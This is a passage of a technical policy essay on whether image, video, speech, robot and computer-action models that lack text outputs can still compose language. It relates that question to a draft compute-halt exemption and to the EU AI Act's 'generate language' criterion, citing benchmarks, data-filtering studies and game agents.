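Leaving material out of the training data from the start avoids the question of what survives later removal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on a topic rather than an output type. The team used a multi-stage filter to remove text about biological threats from training data, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data lacked much of the knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and the team saw no harm to unrelated abilities.

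The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models were still substantially resistant to learning it, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of safeguards added after training, which try to suppress knowledge a model already has. Earlier safeguards of that kind had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning.

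These runs were about as large as the ones that restored Chameleon's ability to produce pictures and π0.5's ability to produce captions. The table gives estimates of their computation, which assume the chips ran at full rated speed for the first two and use the usual rule of thumb for the third.

| Experiment | Why the ability was missing | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anole | Output rows apparently scrambled | 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP | Pictures returned |
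| π0.5, merged | Robot training had overwritten it | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP | Most language returned, with the parent's weights |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Filter had removed it from the data | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | Models still resisted |

The abilities are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. Reconnecting an output takes little training if the layers below have already learned to produce it, but otherwise the model has to learn everything from the new data.

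HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni is evidence for the same conclusion. Naver trained the model's new output rows on 302 billion tokens, and the layers beneath them came from a text model that had never produced pictures or sound. Anole's developers used about 18 million tokens, counting three passes through their images. This more than 10,000-fold difference is only a rough indication, because Naver may have used far more tokens than it needed and its model also had to learn sound.

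Filtering has a gap too, because the *Deep Ignorance* models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They could do this because they can read. A network that had never learned any language could not understand a supplied textbook, so a complete absence of language should be harder to get around this way than the absence of one topic.

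It would also be harder to achieve. The same fact can appear in a research paper, a lecture or an exam, and the project's materials include prompts for using a language model to convert scientific documents into lectures or exams. Language is even more widespread. A developer can easily leave text files out of a video model's training data, but street signs, subtitles and speech would remain in the footage.

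### How much later training is a fair test?

Leaving language out of the training data gives the best support for the weights reading, because the network has had nothing to learn language from. The retraining reading is harder to satisfy. The 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* are a demanding test for a safeguard but a small amount of training by the standards of the MIRI draft. A developer could train a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens, 800 times as many, before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

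The invented robot model's allowance of 24 billion tokens would probably be enough for it to learn to write something readable, even if it had never seen a word before. The allowance is about two-thirds of the roughly 35 billion tokens of plain text that Gato saw, and Gato's replies were in English, though often wrong. If the model had ten times as many weights, the allowance would fall to 2.4 billion tokens, so a very large model might pass the test simply because retraining it takes so much compute.

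A fixed allowance therefore reflects a model's size more than what it has learned. Anyone could train a second Gato without an exemption, so inspectors would need to know whether the exempt training gives a model a head start, meaning that it learns to write sooner or ends up writing better than a new network given the same text. Chameleon's frozen layers gave Anole a very large head start in drawing. A video or robot model trained without any language might get a smaller head start from what it had learned about objects and events, but inspectors couldn't tell how large it was from the model's vocabulary or its first attempts at a sentence.

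## Text and code in generated images, video and speech

If a video model learned language from the signs, subtitles and speech in its training footage, it would produce words as images or sound, and an inspector who looked only for text tokens would miss them. Under the fixed-decoder condition, these words count as the model's own if ordinary character or speech recognition can transcribe them and they suit varied requests.

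Legible words alone don't meet that condition, because the user may have supplied them. An image model asked to "write 'Madrid' on the sign" only has to copy the word. A model asked to "write the capital of Spain on the sign" has to find the word itself, which is a simple case of composing. Only composing shows an ability to use language, but most benchmarks for text in images measure copying.

### How much text an image model can copy

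LongText-Bench, a common benchmark, has become too easy. Its passages average 120 characters. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) lists published scores for current strong models, all between 96 and 99 per cent. Until recently, Chinese was much harder than English. According to *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 95.6 per cent in English and 61.9 in Chinese, while GPT Image 2 scores about 96 in both.

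The MOSS-Image team built LongLongTextBench from 240 literary passages that average 1,340 characters. Software reads each generated image and counts how many of the requested words appear in it, ignoring their order, so a jumbled passage could get full marks. In the group with the longest English passages, GPT Image 2 reproduced 97.3 per cent of the words and the open model MOSS-Image 97.1 per cent. Seedream 5.0 Pro's score fell from 92.8 per cent in the shortest group to 41.7 per cent in the longest.

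*UltraText Bench* (2026) spreads the text over several places in a scene, such as a shop sign, a menu and a plate with opening hours. An AI judge rates each image from 0 to 100, mainly for correct and legible text. These are the English scores at three levels of difficulty:

| Model | About 490 characters | About 1,020 characters | About 2,390 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
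| Nano Banana 2 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 97.7 | 93.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 86.5 | 71.6 | 42.9 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 86.8 | 63.6 | 35.7 |

For most of these models, errors become common somewhere between 500 and 2,500 characters, though the harder prompts also ask for more separate pieces of text. The best model hardly declines at 2,390 characters, or about 430 English words, so an image can contain a full page of prose.

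Computer code is one of the benchmark's 24 categories. The prompt supplies the program and the judge rates how well the image reproduces it, but nobody runs the result. The ratings are also too coarse for code, since one image of a program received top marks although some of its small characters had degraded. If a model drew 99.9 per cent of characters correctly and its errors were independent, a 2,000-character program would contain two errors on average, and only about one copy in seven would be free of errors.

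*UltraText Bench* mentions earlier work in which AI readers silently corrected wrongly drawn letters in images. A reader that does this can hide an image model's mistakes, so it would be a poor decoder for testing whether that model can write.

In all these tests, the prompt contains every word that the image should show. The complete MOSS-Image product also accepts requests of fewer than ten words, but then GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, writes the text and plans the layout before the image model draws the image.

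### A video model that answers exam questions

A model that solves a problem on screen seems to do more than copy. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave school and university questions to Sora 2, OpenAI's video model. Each question appeared in both the prompt and a picture. The prompt told the model to write out a solution in the video and speak the final answer. Another AI model then separately marked the last frame and a transcript of the audio.

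| Test | Last frame | Sound | GPT-5, answering in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 67.0% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 33.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1% | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.5% | 57.6% | 85.7% |
| MMMU (university questions with pictures) | 38.3% | 69.2% | 77.0% |

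Tong and colleagues first checked whether Sora 2 had memorised the answers by having language models write new versions of the mathematics problems with different numbers. The scores hardly changed, so memorisation is unlikely, but the test doesn't show which part of the system did the arithmetic.

Among 115 cases in which both the picture and the sound gave the right answer, only 13.9 per cent had a fully correct written solution on screen. In 43.5 per cent, the working was illegible or illogical, so the right answer probably came from something other than the working shown.

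One possible source is a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request before the video model receives it. Tong and colleagues could not switch off any rewriter inside Sora 2, so they tested Wan 2.5, an Alibaba video model that lets users turn its rewriter off. With the rewriter on, the last frame was correct for 78.4 per cent of GSM8K questions and 74.1 per cent of MMLU questions. With it off, both scores were zero. On MMMU, the score dropped from 47 to 2 per cent. Tong and colleagues concluded that Sora 2's answers might come from a rewriter too, although testing Wan 2.5 can't establish how Sora 2 works.

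Later work supports their suspicion. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) counted a mathematics solution as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right. Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 each scored 10.6 per cent.

A year after the Wan 2.5 test, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated it with newer models and a stricter design in *Pixel is All You Need*. They drew cards with a printed question and an empty answer box, and gave every model the same instruction to complete the task on the card. The six kinds of task included copying a string of characters, arithmetic and general knowledge. With Alibaba's models, they changed only the rewriter's setting and kept the card, instruction and random seed the same.

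A higher score with the rewriter on doesn't prove that the rewriter supplied the answers. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) notes that rewriting a prompt can improve benchmark scores without any claim about reasoning. Chu and colleagues therefore added a third condition for models whose rewritten prompts they could edit. They deleted the answer from the rewritten prompt and changed nothing else.

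| Model | Output | Rewriter off | Rewriter on | Rewriter on, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | Video | 0% | 83.3% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | Video | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | Image | 0% | 91.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Image | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | Image | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |

The last column is the strongest evidence that these models copy the answer from the prompt. A detailed prompt that didn't contain the answer did not help. Without a rewriter, Wan 3.0 left the box empty or filled it with scribbles such as "#ab)".

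Even copying text is less reliable in video than in still images. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 300 prompts, including advertisements and scientific videos, and found that convincing footage could still contain incorrect text. *Neural Computers* (2026) describes video models that draw command-line sessions, in which a user types commands and the computer prints replies. These models imitate scrolling and the wrapping of long lines well, but they don't keep the characters stable enough to do a computer's work.

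### Whether an image generator can learn to answer

With the rewriter off, Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX.3-klein failed even to copy a string printed on the card, so the zeros in the rewriter test may have occurred because the models did not understand what to do with the box. Chu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four image generators on completed cards, with a separate low-rank adaptation for each task. Scores on copying rose to between 80 and 93 per cent, but scores on arithmetic and factual questions stayed between 0 and 2 per cent, even for questions from the training set.

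The generators had learned to use the box but not to work out what to put in it. One of them, FLUX.3-klein, learned to write new words backwards, succeeding in 92 per cent of cases. It never succeeded when the instruction on the card was instead to write the word without its first letter, a rule it had not been trained on.

These runs lasted only 2,500 updates each, so they provide little evidence about the retraining reading, which would allow far more training. They do suggest that the image generators, unlike Chameleon, had no hidden ability that could be reconnected.

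These four products do, however, contain language models that can answer such questions. An image generator usually takes its instructions from a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into lists of values, and in these products the encoder is a language model. When Chu and colleagues used the encoders as chatbots, the encoders answered at least 83 per cent of the arithmetic questions and 86 per cent of the factual ones. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the values passed to the generator also contained information about the answer. From those values, the encoder's own output head ranked the first token of the correct answer among its ten most likely tokens for 140 of 150 factual questions, but the generator wrote none of those answers.

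Models that produce text and pictures within one network showed the same division. BAGEL's text side answered 83 per cent of the questions in words, but its picture side answered fewer than 2 per cent in the box, even after training on completed cards. SenseNova can write out its reasoning before it draws. Its picture was correct in 287 of the 290 cases where that reasoning contained the right answer, and in one case out of ten where it did not.

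The best closed products were GPT-Image-2.5, which filled in 98 per cent of the cards correctly, and two Google models, which scored 92 and 94 per cent. Nobody outside these companies can run the image components alone, because a language model always takes part. According to OpenAI's documentation, a language model revises the prompt. According to Google's, its Gemini image models always generate text reasoning before they draw.

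The *MMGR* results fit this account. Google's Nano Banana Pro solved 72.7 per cent of the mathematics problems inside an image, with correct steps, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.1 per cent on the same problems in text. The two scores should be about this close if a language model solves the problem and the image component writes the solution out neatly. No other image model in the comparison scored above 27 per cent.

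Image models do worse when the answer has to be a drawing. *MathGen* (2026) tested models on 420 problems that call for diagrams, graphs or geometric constructions. The best closed model got 53.7 per cent right, and open models got between 1 and 11 per cent. A prompt rewriter can add a short answer such as "Madrid" to a prompt more easily than it can specify every line of a geometric construction.

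### Language models that work in pixels

These generators may fail because pictures are a bad medium for learning language, or only because developers trained them for a different purpose. Researchers have tested the first possibility by training models on pictures of text from the start.

PIXEL, which Rust and colleagues introduced in 2023, began this line of work, according to *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026). It has no text vocabulary. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) sets out how such a model works:

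1. A program draws the text as an image of height H and width W.
2. It cuts the image into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = H · W / P² patches. A strip 16 pixels high and 800 wide makes 50 patches of 16 by 16.
3. The model turns the colour values x(i) of each patch into a list h(i) = x(i) · W_E + b_E + e(i), where W_E and b_E are learned weights and e(i) records the patch's position.
4. In training, the developer hides some patches and the model learns to redraw them.

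Models of this kind accept anything a computer can draw as input, so a new alphabet needs no new tokens. But they only fill gaps in existing text and can't write a continuation. Developers use them for tasks such as classifying sentences.

*PIXAR* (Tai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first pixel-based language model that could generate text. It predicts the next piece of an image from the pieces before it, as other language models predict the next token. At first the letters were noisy, which the team attributed to the training objective. When several next words are plausible, a model trained to match all of them tends to draw a blurred mixture. A further stage of adversarial training, which normally uses a second network to tell generated samples from real ones, made the text easier to read. It also added 8.1 points on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage,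 and 8.5 on bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. PIXAR then generated text about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a successor that reads words as pictures, which helps it cope with deliberately altered spelling, but has an ordinary output head for text tokens. An inspector could therefore tell from its files that it can output natural language. The same check would miss PIXAR, which was built to write but does so in pixels.

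Chu and colleagues trained small models to read a question, work on it and write the answer, all on one canvas of 192 by 192 pixels (256 by 256 for word problems). The models have between 7.6 million and 458 million weights and no text encoder. They produce pixels by flow matching, the method that π0.7 uses for movements. For a word problem about someone who gains and loses objects, the model draws a frame with the first step of the calculation, then takes that frame as input and adds another step, repeating this until it has filled in the answer.

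A model with 130 million weights that worked frame by frame solved 78.6 per cent of new word problems, compared with 1.2 per cent for a model of the same size that had to draw the answer at once. Across arithmetic and factual questions, the share of frames with an error fell from 17.4 per cent in the smallest model to 3.7 per cent in the largest, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.36), where N is the number of weights.

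These models have no text input, so nobody could have given them the answers as text. The decoder is also very simple. The canvas is a grid of cells, each 8 pixels wide and 16 high, and the decoder matches each cell in the answer rows to the nearest character in a fixed font. A black-and-white table of the 95 printable ASCII characters at that size takes 1,520 bytes, far too little to supply grammar or arithmetic.

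However, the models answer only with numbers, names and short facts about 300 invented people, and two answer rows on the smaller canvas hold only 48 characters. These answers show that a network can compose text in pixels, but not that it can write an essay. PIXAR's continuations are better evidence that a network can write prose this way, though only at the level of a 2019 language model.

Still, training the largest model on the text tasks took only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is 0.5% of the MIRI draft's approval threshold. A drafter therefore can't assume that a model won't learn to write just because it outputs only pictures. The big commercial generators fail at composing text because of how their developers trained them.

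### Speech models that never see text

Speech is a more natural place to look for language, since children learn to talk before they can read. A "textless" model learns from recordings without transcripts. Its developers turn the sound into tokens or continuous values and train the model to continue a recording.

Speech language models have performed poorly compared with text models. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) estimates that their grammatical and semantic abilities improve with additional computation up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than those of text models. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this may overstate the problem, because the earlier study used the same training settings at every scale.

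Part of the difficulty is the length of the signal. A second of conversation contains about three words, or four text tokens. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple used a speech representation with 80 frames per second, so the same content takes up 20 times as many positions. A speech model also has to learn voices, pauses and background noise, which a text model does not need to learn.

The Apple team trained a model with 16 billion weights on tens of millions of hours of conversation. At three words a second, even ten million hours would contain about 108 billion words, roughly four times as many as Gato's plain text. The model produced expressive speech in several languages and voices but could not stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues put current textless models at the level of a three- to four-year-old child, and consider further scaling impractical without a better method or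 added text. Their largest model was not wholly textless, because it used a frozen speech encoder trained on transcripts.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, made a closer comparison. They trained three versions of one small model on the same recordings or their transcripts. One continued text, one continued speech, and one continued speech while also generating a stream of text slightly ahead of it. Speech recognition turned the spoken output into text, and a separate language model then scored every continuation by its perplexity:

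perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(t)),

where p(t) is the probability that the scoring model gave to the t-th of T tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower values suggest more coherent language.

| Version | Perplexity of the continuation |
|---|---|
| Text only | 30.2 |
| Speech with a text stream | 53.0 |
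| Speech only | 186.5 |

The speech-only version sounded right over short stretches. Its sequences of five speech sounds matched real English almost as closely as those of the version with text. The speech-only version resembles the artificial source that Shannon used to produce "PONDENOME", a string with the letter patterns of English but no meaning.

With 4.5 times as many hours of speech, the speech-only model's perplexity fell only from 182 to 149. Llama-Mimi, a much larger speech-only model by another team, reached 52.6. The small model with a text stream reached 52.7 with about a sixteenth of Llama-Mimi's weights and a twenty-fourth of its recordings. All these models began as text models, so the comparison probably overstates how well a model can learn from speech alone.

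A developer who wants a speech model to speak coherently therefore has a strong reason to give it a text stream. An inspector assessing an exemption could then find that stream in the model's files. A textless model would be harder to detect by its components, but at present it would be much worse at language.

### What ordinary recognition software can establish

A complete product such as GPT-Image-2.5 can already output natural language when the decoder is character recognition that doesn't guess at words, because the product gives suitable answers to varied questions. A company could truthfully advertise that the product returns only pictures, and a customer could still use it to get a page of explanation. A drafter who applied the category to complete products would have to say whether a picture of a page counts as text.

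Speech recognition is a less neutral decoder, because modern recognisers learn which words tend to follow one another and may turn a mumble into a plausible phrase. Clear speech from a model with a text stream still passes easily, since the recogniser only has to write down what a person could hear. This bias is more of a problem with textless models. Ramapuram and colleagues did not score their models by transcript because the speech was too hard to transcribe reliably. Their models can produce recognisable words and phrases, so whether they output natural language depends on the minimum quality required, as with Gato.

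The image and video generators that Chu and colleagues separated from their rewriters do not meet the condition, because they composed almost nothing. They are the best candidates so far for an exemption, as long as it covers only the generator. However, the generator isn't much use alone. MOSS-Image's generator has 5 billion weights and takes its prompts from a language model with 9 billion. Anyone who receives the whole package also receives that language model, and could use it as a chatbot by adding only its ordinary text output head, which is public.

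## Text and code produced through actions, and actions and pictures produced through text

An image generator such as the one in MOSS-Image relies on a language model to compose the words in its pictures. An agent that operates a computer might not need one. Its official outputs are actions, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse, but it can write prose or code by pressing the right keys in a text editor, without outputting any text tokens.

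### A vocabulary of keys and mouse movements

FDM-1, described in Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, takes in video of a computer screen and predicts the user's next action. Its output vocabulary has tokens for key presses, key releases, scrolling and mouse movements. Each mouse movement has a horizontal and a vertical component, and each component falls into one of 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones.

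Most screen recordings come without a log of the keys pressed, so the company had to reconstruct one. It trained a second model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors to infer each action from its effect. For example, if a "K" appears on the screen, somebody probably pressed the K key. The second model then labelled 11 million hours of video, and FDM-1 learned from part of it. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, by the research group p(doom), describes a similar labelling model, which takes ten screenshots and writes a list of key presses, clicks and scrolls.

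This method would undermine a cap on text in the training data. Once labelled, a recording of someone writing an email contains the email letter by letter, even if the developer's files hold only video and key presses. Standard Intelligence mentions coding livestreams among the videos that have accumulated online. FDM-1's training also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, about 36 times the amount of plain text in Gato's training data. The transcripts were mainly meant to ground the model in language and prepare it for instructions.

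Even so, someone who inspected FDM-1's output vocabulary might conclude that it cannot output natural language, because the vocabulary officially consists of keys and mouse movements. Tracing the model's origins would not reveal a language model either, because the company did not start from one when training it.

It is unclear whether FDM-1 can compose text or code. Its score on Standard Intelligence's typing test rose with more training, though more slowly with the automatically labelled recordings than with the contractors' recordings. But people taking typing tests usually copy words from the screen. In the published demonstrations, FDM-1 shapes a gear in the design program Blender, finds a bug in a mock banking app and steers a car, but it doesn't write a letter or a program of its own.

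If the agent did write one, the fixed-decoder condition would be easy to apply. A keyboard layout is a table of about a hundred keys that existed long before the test and contains no grammar. The tester would have to use a plain editor, since autocomplete can supply words, and disconnect the internet, since the agent could otherwise open a chatbot in a browser and copy its answer.

Models of this kind could grow large enough to need an exemption. FDM-1's video encoder fits about 1 hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, so 11 million hours would make about 6.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 25 billion weights trained once on all of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* announces $75 million for much larger training runs and predicts superhuman performance on general computer tasks.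 Exempting every model without text tokens might therefore exempt one of the general systems that a halt is supposed to stop.

### Code typed one key at a time

Language models connected to a keyboard provide better evidence of composing. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested five models in the code editor VS Code on 300 programming tasks, with at most 20 steps per task. In one condition, the models could only type and use the mouse, and in another they could also edit files and run commands directly.

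| Model | Keyboard and mouse only | With file and system commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.2% | 8.9% |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models had the same knowledge of programming when they had to type. They often clicked in the wrong place or typed into a search bar instead of the file. A model can therefore do poorly through a keyboard because it handles the screen clumsily, and an inspector who took the poor result as evidence of weak language ability would underestimate the model.

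These models date from 2024, and their successors are much better at operating a computer through its screen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026) reported in February that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could fill out web forms and coordinate information across several browser tabs.

### Game agents

Keyboard agents are often trained on computer games. Most of the keys they press there are controls, such as W, which usually means "walk forward", so an agent with a full keyboard can play for hours without spelling a word.

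Three recent agents nevertheless write fluently, because their developers started with models that already could. In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on the adventure game Genshin Impact. Five times a second, the model writes a line of ordinary text that gives three numbers for the mouse and then the keys to hold down in each of six 33-millisecond slots. The developers left the original language model's vocabulary unchanged. At one letter per slot, the agent could in principle type 30 characters a second in a text editor, or about 330 words a minute.

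*Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, uses three basic commands, for pressing keys, moving the mouse and clicking. A fourth command, "Think", produces written reasoning. To collect examples of reasoning, the developers asked players to say their thoughts aloud and turned the recordings into text. The training data also included records of AI agents writing software.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes a small version of Gemini, Google's general model. The resulting agent writes structured text, which a program converts into mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. The agent also writes its reasoning and its conversation with the player in the same stream of text.

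Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) built *NitroGen* from the design of a robot model, removing the part that reads language. It takes in one picture of a game and outputs the next 16 moves on a gamepad.

| Agent | Output | Main training data | Text composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDM-1 | Keys, scrolling, mouse | Part of 11 million hours of screen recordings | None reported |
| Lumine | Keys and mouse, written as text | 1,731 hours of one game, then 215 hours with instructions or reasoning | Reasoning |
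| Game-TARS | Keys and mouse, written as text | Over 20,000 hours of games, plus general text and images | Reasoning |
| SIMA 2 | 96 keys and mouse, written as text | Human play with instructions, plus Gemini's own training data | Reasoning and conversation |
| NitroGen | 16 buttons and 4 joystick values | 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games | None |

All of them play reasonably well. Lumine completed more than 80 per cent of short tasks and finished a five-hour storyline. In Minecraft, Game-TARS succeeded in 72 per cent of exploration tasks, 55 per cent of menu tasks and 66 per cent of fights, compared with 42, 37 and 32 per cent for the best earlier agents. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. NitroGen's pretraining improved its success at some tasks in an unfamiliar game by up to 52 per cent, compared with a network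 that learned the game from scratch.

The predecessor, SIMA 1, also used a keyboard and mouse but couldn't reason in words or hold a conversation. It had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. Both agents had a keyboard that could type English, but only the Gemini-based successor had the language ability to use it that way.

SIMA 2 kept most of that competence after its game training, scoring 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower on graduate-level science. If a company hid the agent's text and passed on only its key presses, the agent would fit the category only under the product reading, as RT-2 would if its mask were always on.

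The case for exempting NitroGen is much stronger, because nobody trained it to continue or answer writing, although its training footage includes some, such as the chat that runs beside a livestream. Its gamepad output could still carry text. Sixteen buttons allow 65,536 combinations, enough to encode two one-byte characters at each moment of play, and people do type on consoles by picking letters from an on-screen keyboard.

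### A keyboard and a steering wheel

Standard Intelligence also fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data and connected it to a car through a web page, and the model made the turns around a block in San Francisco. At each moment it could only press the left arrow, press the right arrow or do nothing.

Three options are few, but a more complete car controller could have more actions than a keyboard. If it could set the steering to 21 positions and the brakes to 5 levels, it would have 105 combinations, compared with the 96 keys that SIMA 2 can press. By the measure Shannon used for the telegraph, the car's controls could then carry slightly more English than the keyboard.

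A controller that outputs key presses can type letters on any ordinary computer, and in a command window those letters can delete files or start another program. A controller that outputs steering changes turns a car's wheels, and its actions become letters only if somebody devises a code and records the car's movements. The two controllers' training data probably differ too, since people write with keyboards and hardly ever with steering wheels. A rule that exempted "action models" would cover both controllers, so it would need to list the permitted actions and their effects.

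A model with a short list of possible outputs may still have broader abilities. The network that chose among the three driving options was first trained on general computer use, and less than an hour of driving data may have left much of that training intact. If the category "cannot output natural language" is judged by a model's weights, a steering controller trained only on driving would fit it better.

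### Robots that write by hand

A robot arm can also produce text by writing with a pen. In *Grip, Trace, Write*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to hold a pen and write with it. The controller outputs 34 values, for 25 finger joints, 2 wrist joints and 7 arm joints, plus a signal to stop. Its training set contained digits, capital letters, 15 English words and 118 Chinese characters. On average it completed 94.8 per cent of the requested line to within a millimetre, and 91.6 per cent for English words outside the training set.

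Whoever supplies the pen's path chooses the words the robot writes, because the controller receives that path as input. The controller has only about 250,000 weights, and none of its 217 inputs represents a question or an instruction in words. It fails the fixed-decoder condition for the same reason as the robot that spells a question back.

Other writing robots need less detailed guidance:

- *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* describes one that learned the shapes of all 26 letters, in capitals and lower case, from 3,142 pen movements by 22 people. On average, viewers rated its movements 71.5 for human likeness (*Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026) counts 81.2 per cent of the ratings as better than neutral).
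- The robot in *Human2Robot* (2025) watches a video of a person writing a character and writes the same one, including characters it has not seen before.
- *Look Before Acting* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model that draws shapes on a whiteboard when instructed to.

None of these experiments required a robot to decide what to write. A developer could add that ability by feeding a language model's output to any of the controllers. The combined system would then write letters and essays by hand, though the controller would have no more knowledge of English than before.

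### Pictures, objects and movements from text

A model that outputs only text can also produce pictures and 3D designs. The drawing format SVG is plain text. One line can give the centre and radius of a circle, and a web browser draws it. Many computer-aided design (CAD) programs accept scripts, in which a line might specify a cylinder ten millimetres high and four across. A 3D printer can then make the part. FDM-1 shaped its gear in Blender with the mouse, but Blender also runs scripts, so a model that outputs only text could write one that makes a similar gear.

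Aggarwal and Welleck measured how well agents reproduce pictures by writing code. Agents with file access scored 48.1 per cent on images of web pages and 25.3 per cent on images of charts. When the researchers added ready-made commands for editor functions, such as a live preview of the page, the scores rose to 79.5 and 61.6 per cent. A rule restricting image output would miss all of these pictures if it applied only to image tokens.

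Text can also control robots. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) divides robot control into two broad approaches, in which either a model writes a program for the robot to run or a network outputs the movements itself. The second approach can also use text to represent the movements, as RT-2 and VLM2VLA do.

A text model does not become good at using a device just by being connected to it. Before any game training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2 per cent of the SIMA Team's tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7 per cent, although the team had worked hard on the instructions. The models needed training in acting, just as FDM-1 would need training in composing. Anyone deciding on an exemption therefore has to consider both the skills in the weights and the devices that can receive the output.

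### Regulating the connection

Pressing the left arrow moves the cursor in a text editor and may turn a character in a game, and in San Francisco it turned a car. A rule about what such a model may do would have to name both the model and what it may be connected to, for example "this controller, connected only to the steering and brakes of this vehicle".

A defender of the exemption can reply that governments can regulate what a model is connected to. This works fairly well in a sealed product. If a carmaker locks the weights inside the vehicle, sends the output only to the steering and brakes, and accepts only approved updates, an inspector can trace every connection and the driver has nowhere to attach a text editor. Even a model that kept all its language ability would have no practical way to write to anyone.

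An online service can achieve something similar, because the company keeps the weights and decides which actions to pass on. Permission for "computer games only" would be too broad, because many online games have a chat box, and once the agent opens it, the W key types a "w" instead of moving the character. The company would have to disable the chat or block the keys that open it. The company's own copy of the weights also needs supervision, because its engineers can connect that copy to anything.

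Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can do little to enforce limits on what the model is connected to. Magne and colleagues published NitroGen's weights together with software that links a model to commercial games, and anyone can write software that links it to something else. This matters little for language in NitroGen's case, because the model has learned so little of it. It would matter more with weights like Lumine's, because that model already outputs text, which a user could read without connecting the model to a new device.

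Developers also train agents to handle new connections. *Game-TARS* randomly changes what the keys do during the model's later training. "Move forward" might switch from W to X, and the written instructions explain the change, so the model learns to follow the instructions rather than the key assignments it has already learned. Lumine completed long missions in two games that were not in its training. The SIMA Team suggests that agents like SIMA 2 might eventually control a real robot by keyboard and mouse.

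The MIRI draft could attach a limit on connections to a carve-out, but the limit would not cover smaller agents. The smallest version of *Game-TARS* uses 2.5 billion weights at a time and was trained further on 526 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this further training took about 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding its vision network and the training of the model it started from. That is below the approval threshold, so its developers, like Gato's, would not have needed a carve-out, and the limit would not have applied.

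## How the EU criterion "generate language" has been applied and disputed

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of "general-purpose" AI models. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces those duties, made the ability to generate language part of its test for which models count as general-purpose. The test covers models partly because they can generate language, while an exemption like the MIRI carve-out would exclude models that can't. The incentive is much the same, since a developer whose model produces no language can expect to avoid the duties.

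For most general-purpose models, the duties are fairly light. The developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in this legal sense, so a dangerous model that does not qualify as general-purpose avoids both sets of duties.

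### The test in paragraph 17

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It gives no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with an "indicative criterion" in two parts:

- The model's training used more than 10^23 FLOP.
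- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

Footnotes add that text includes computer code and that audio includes speech.

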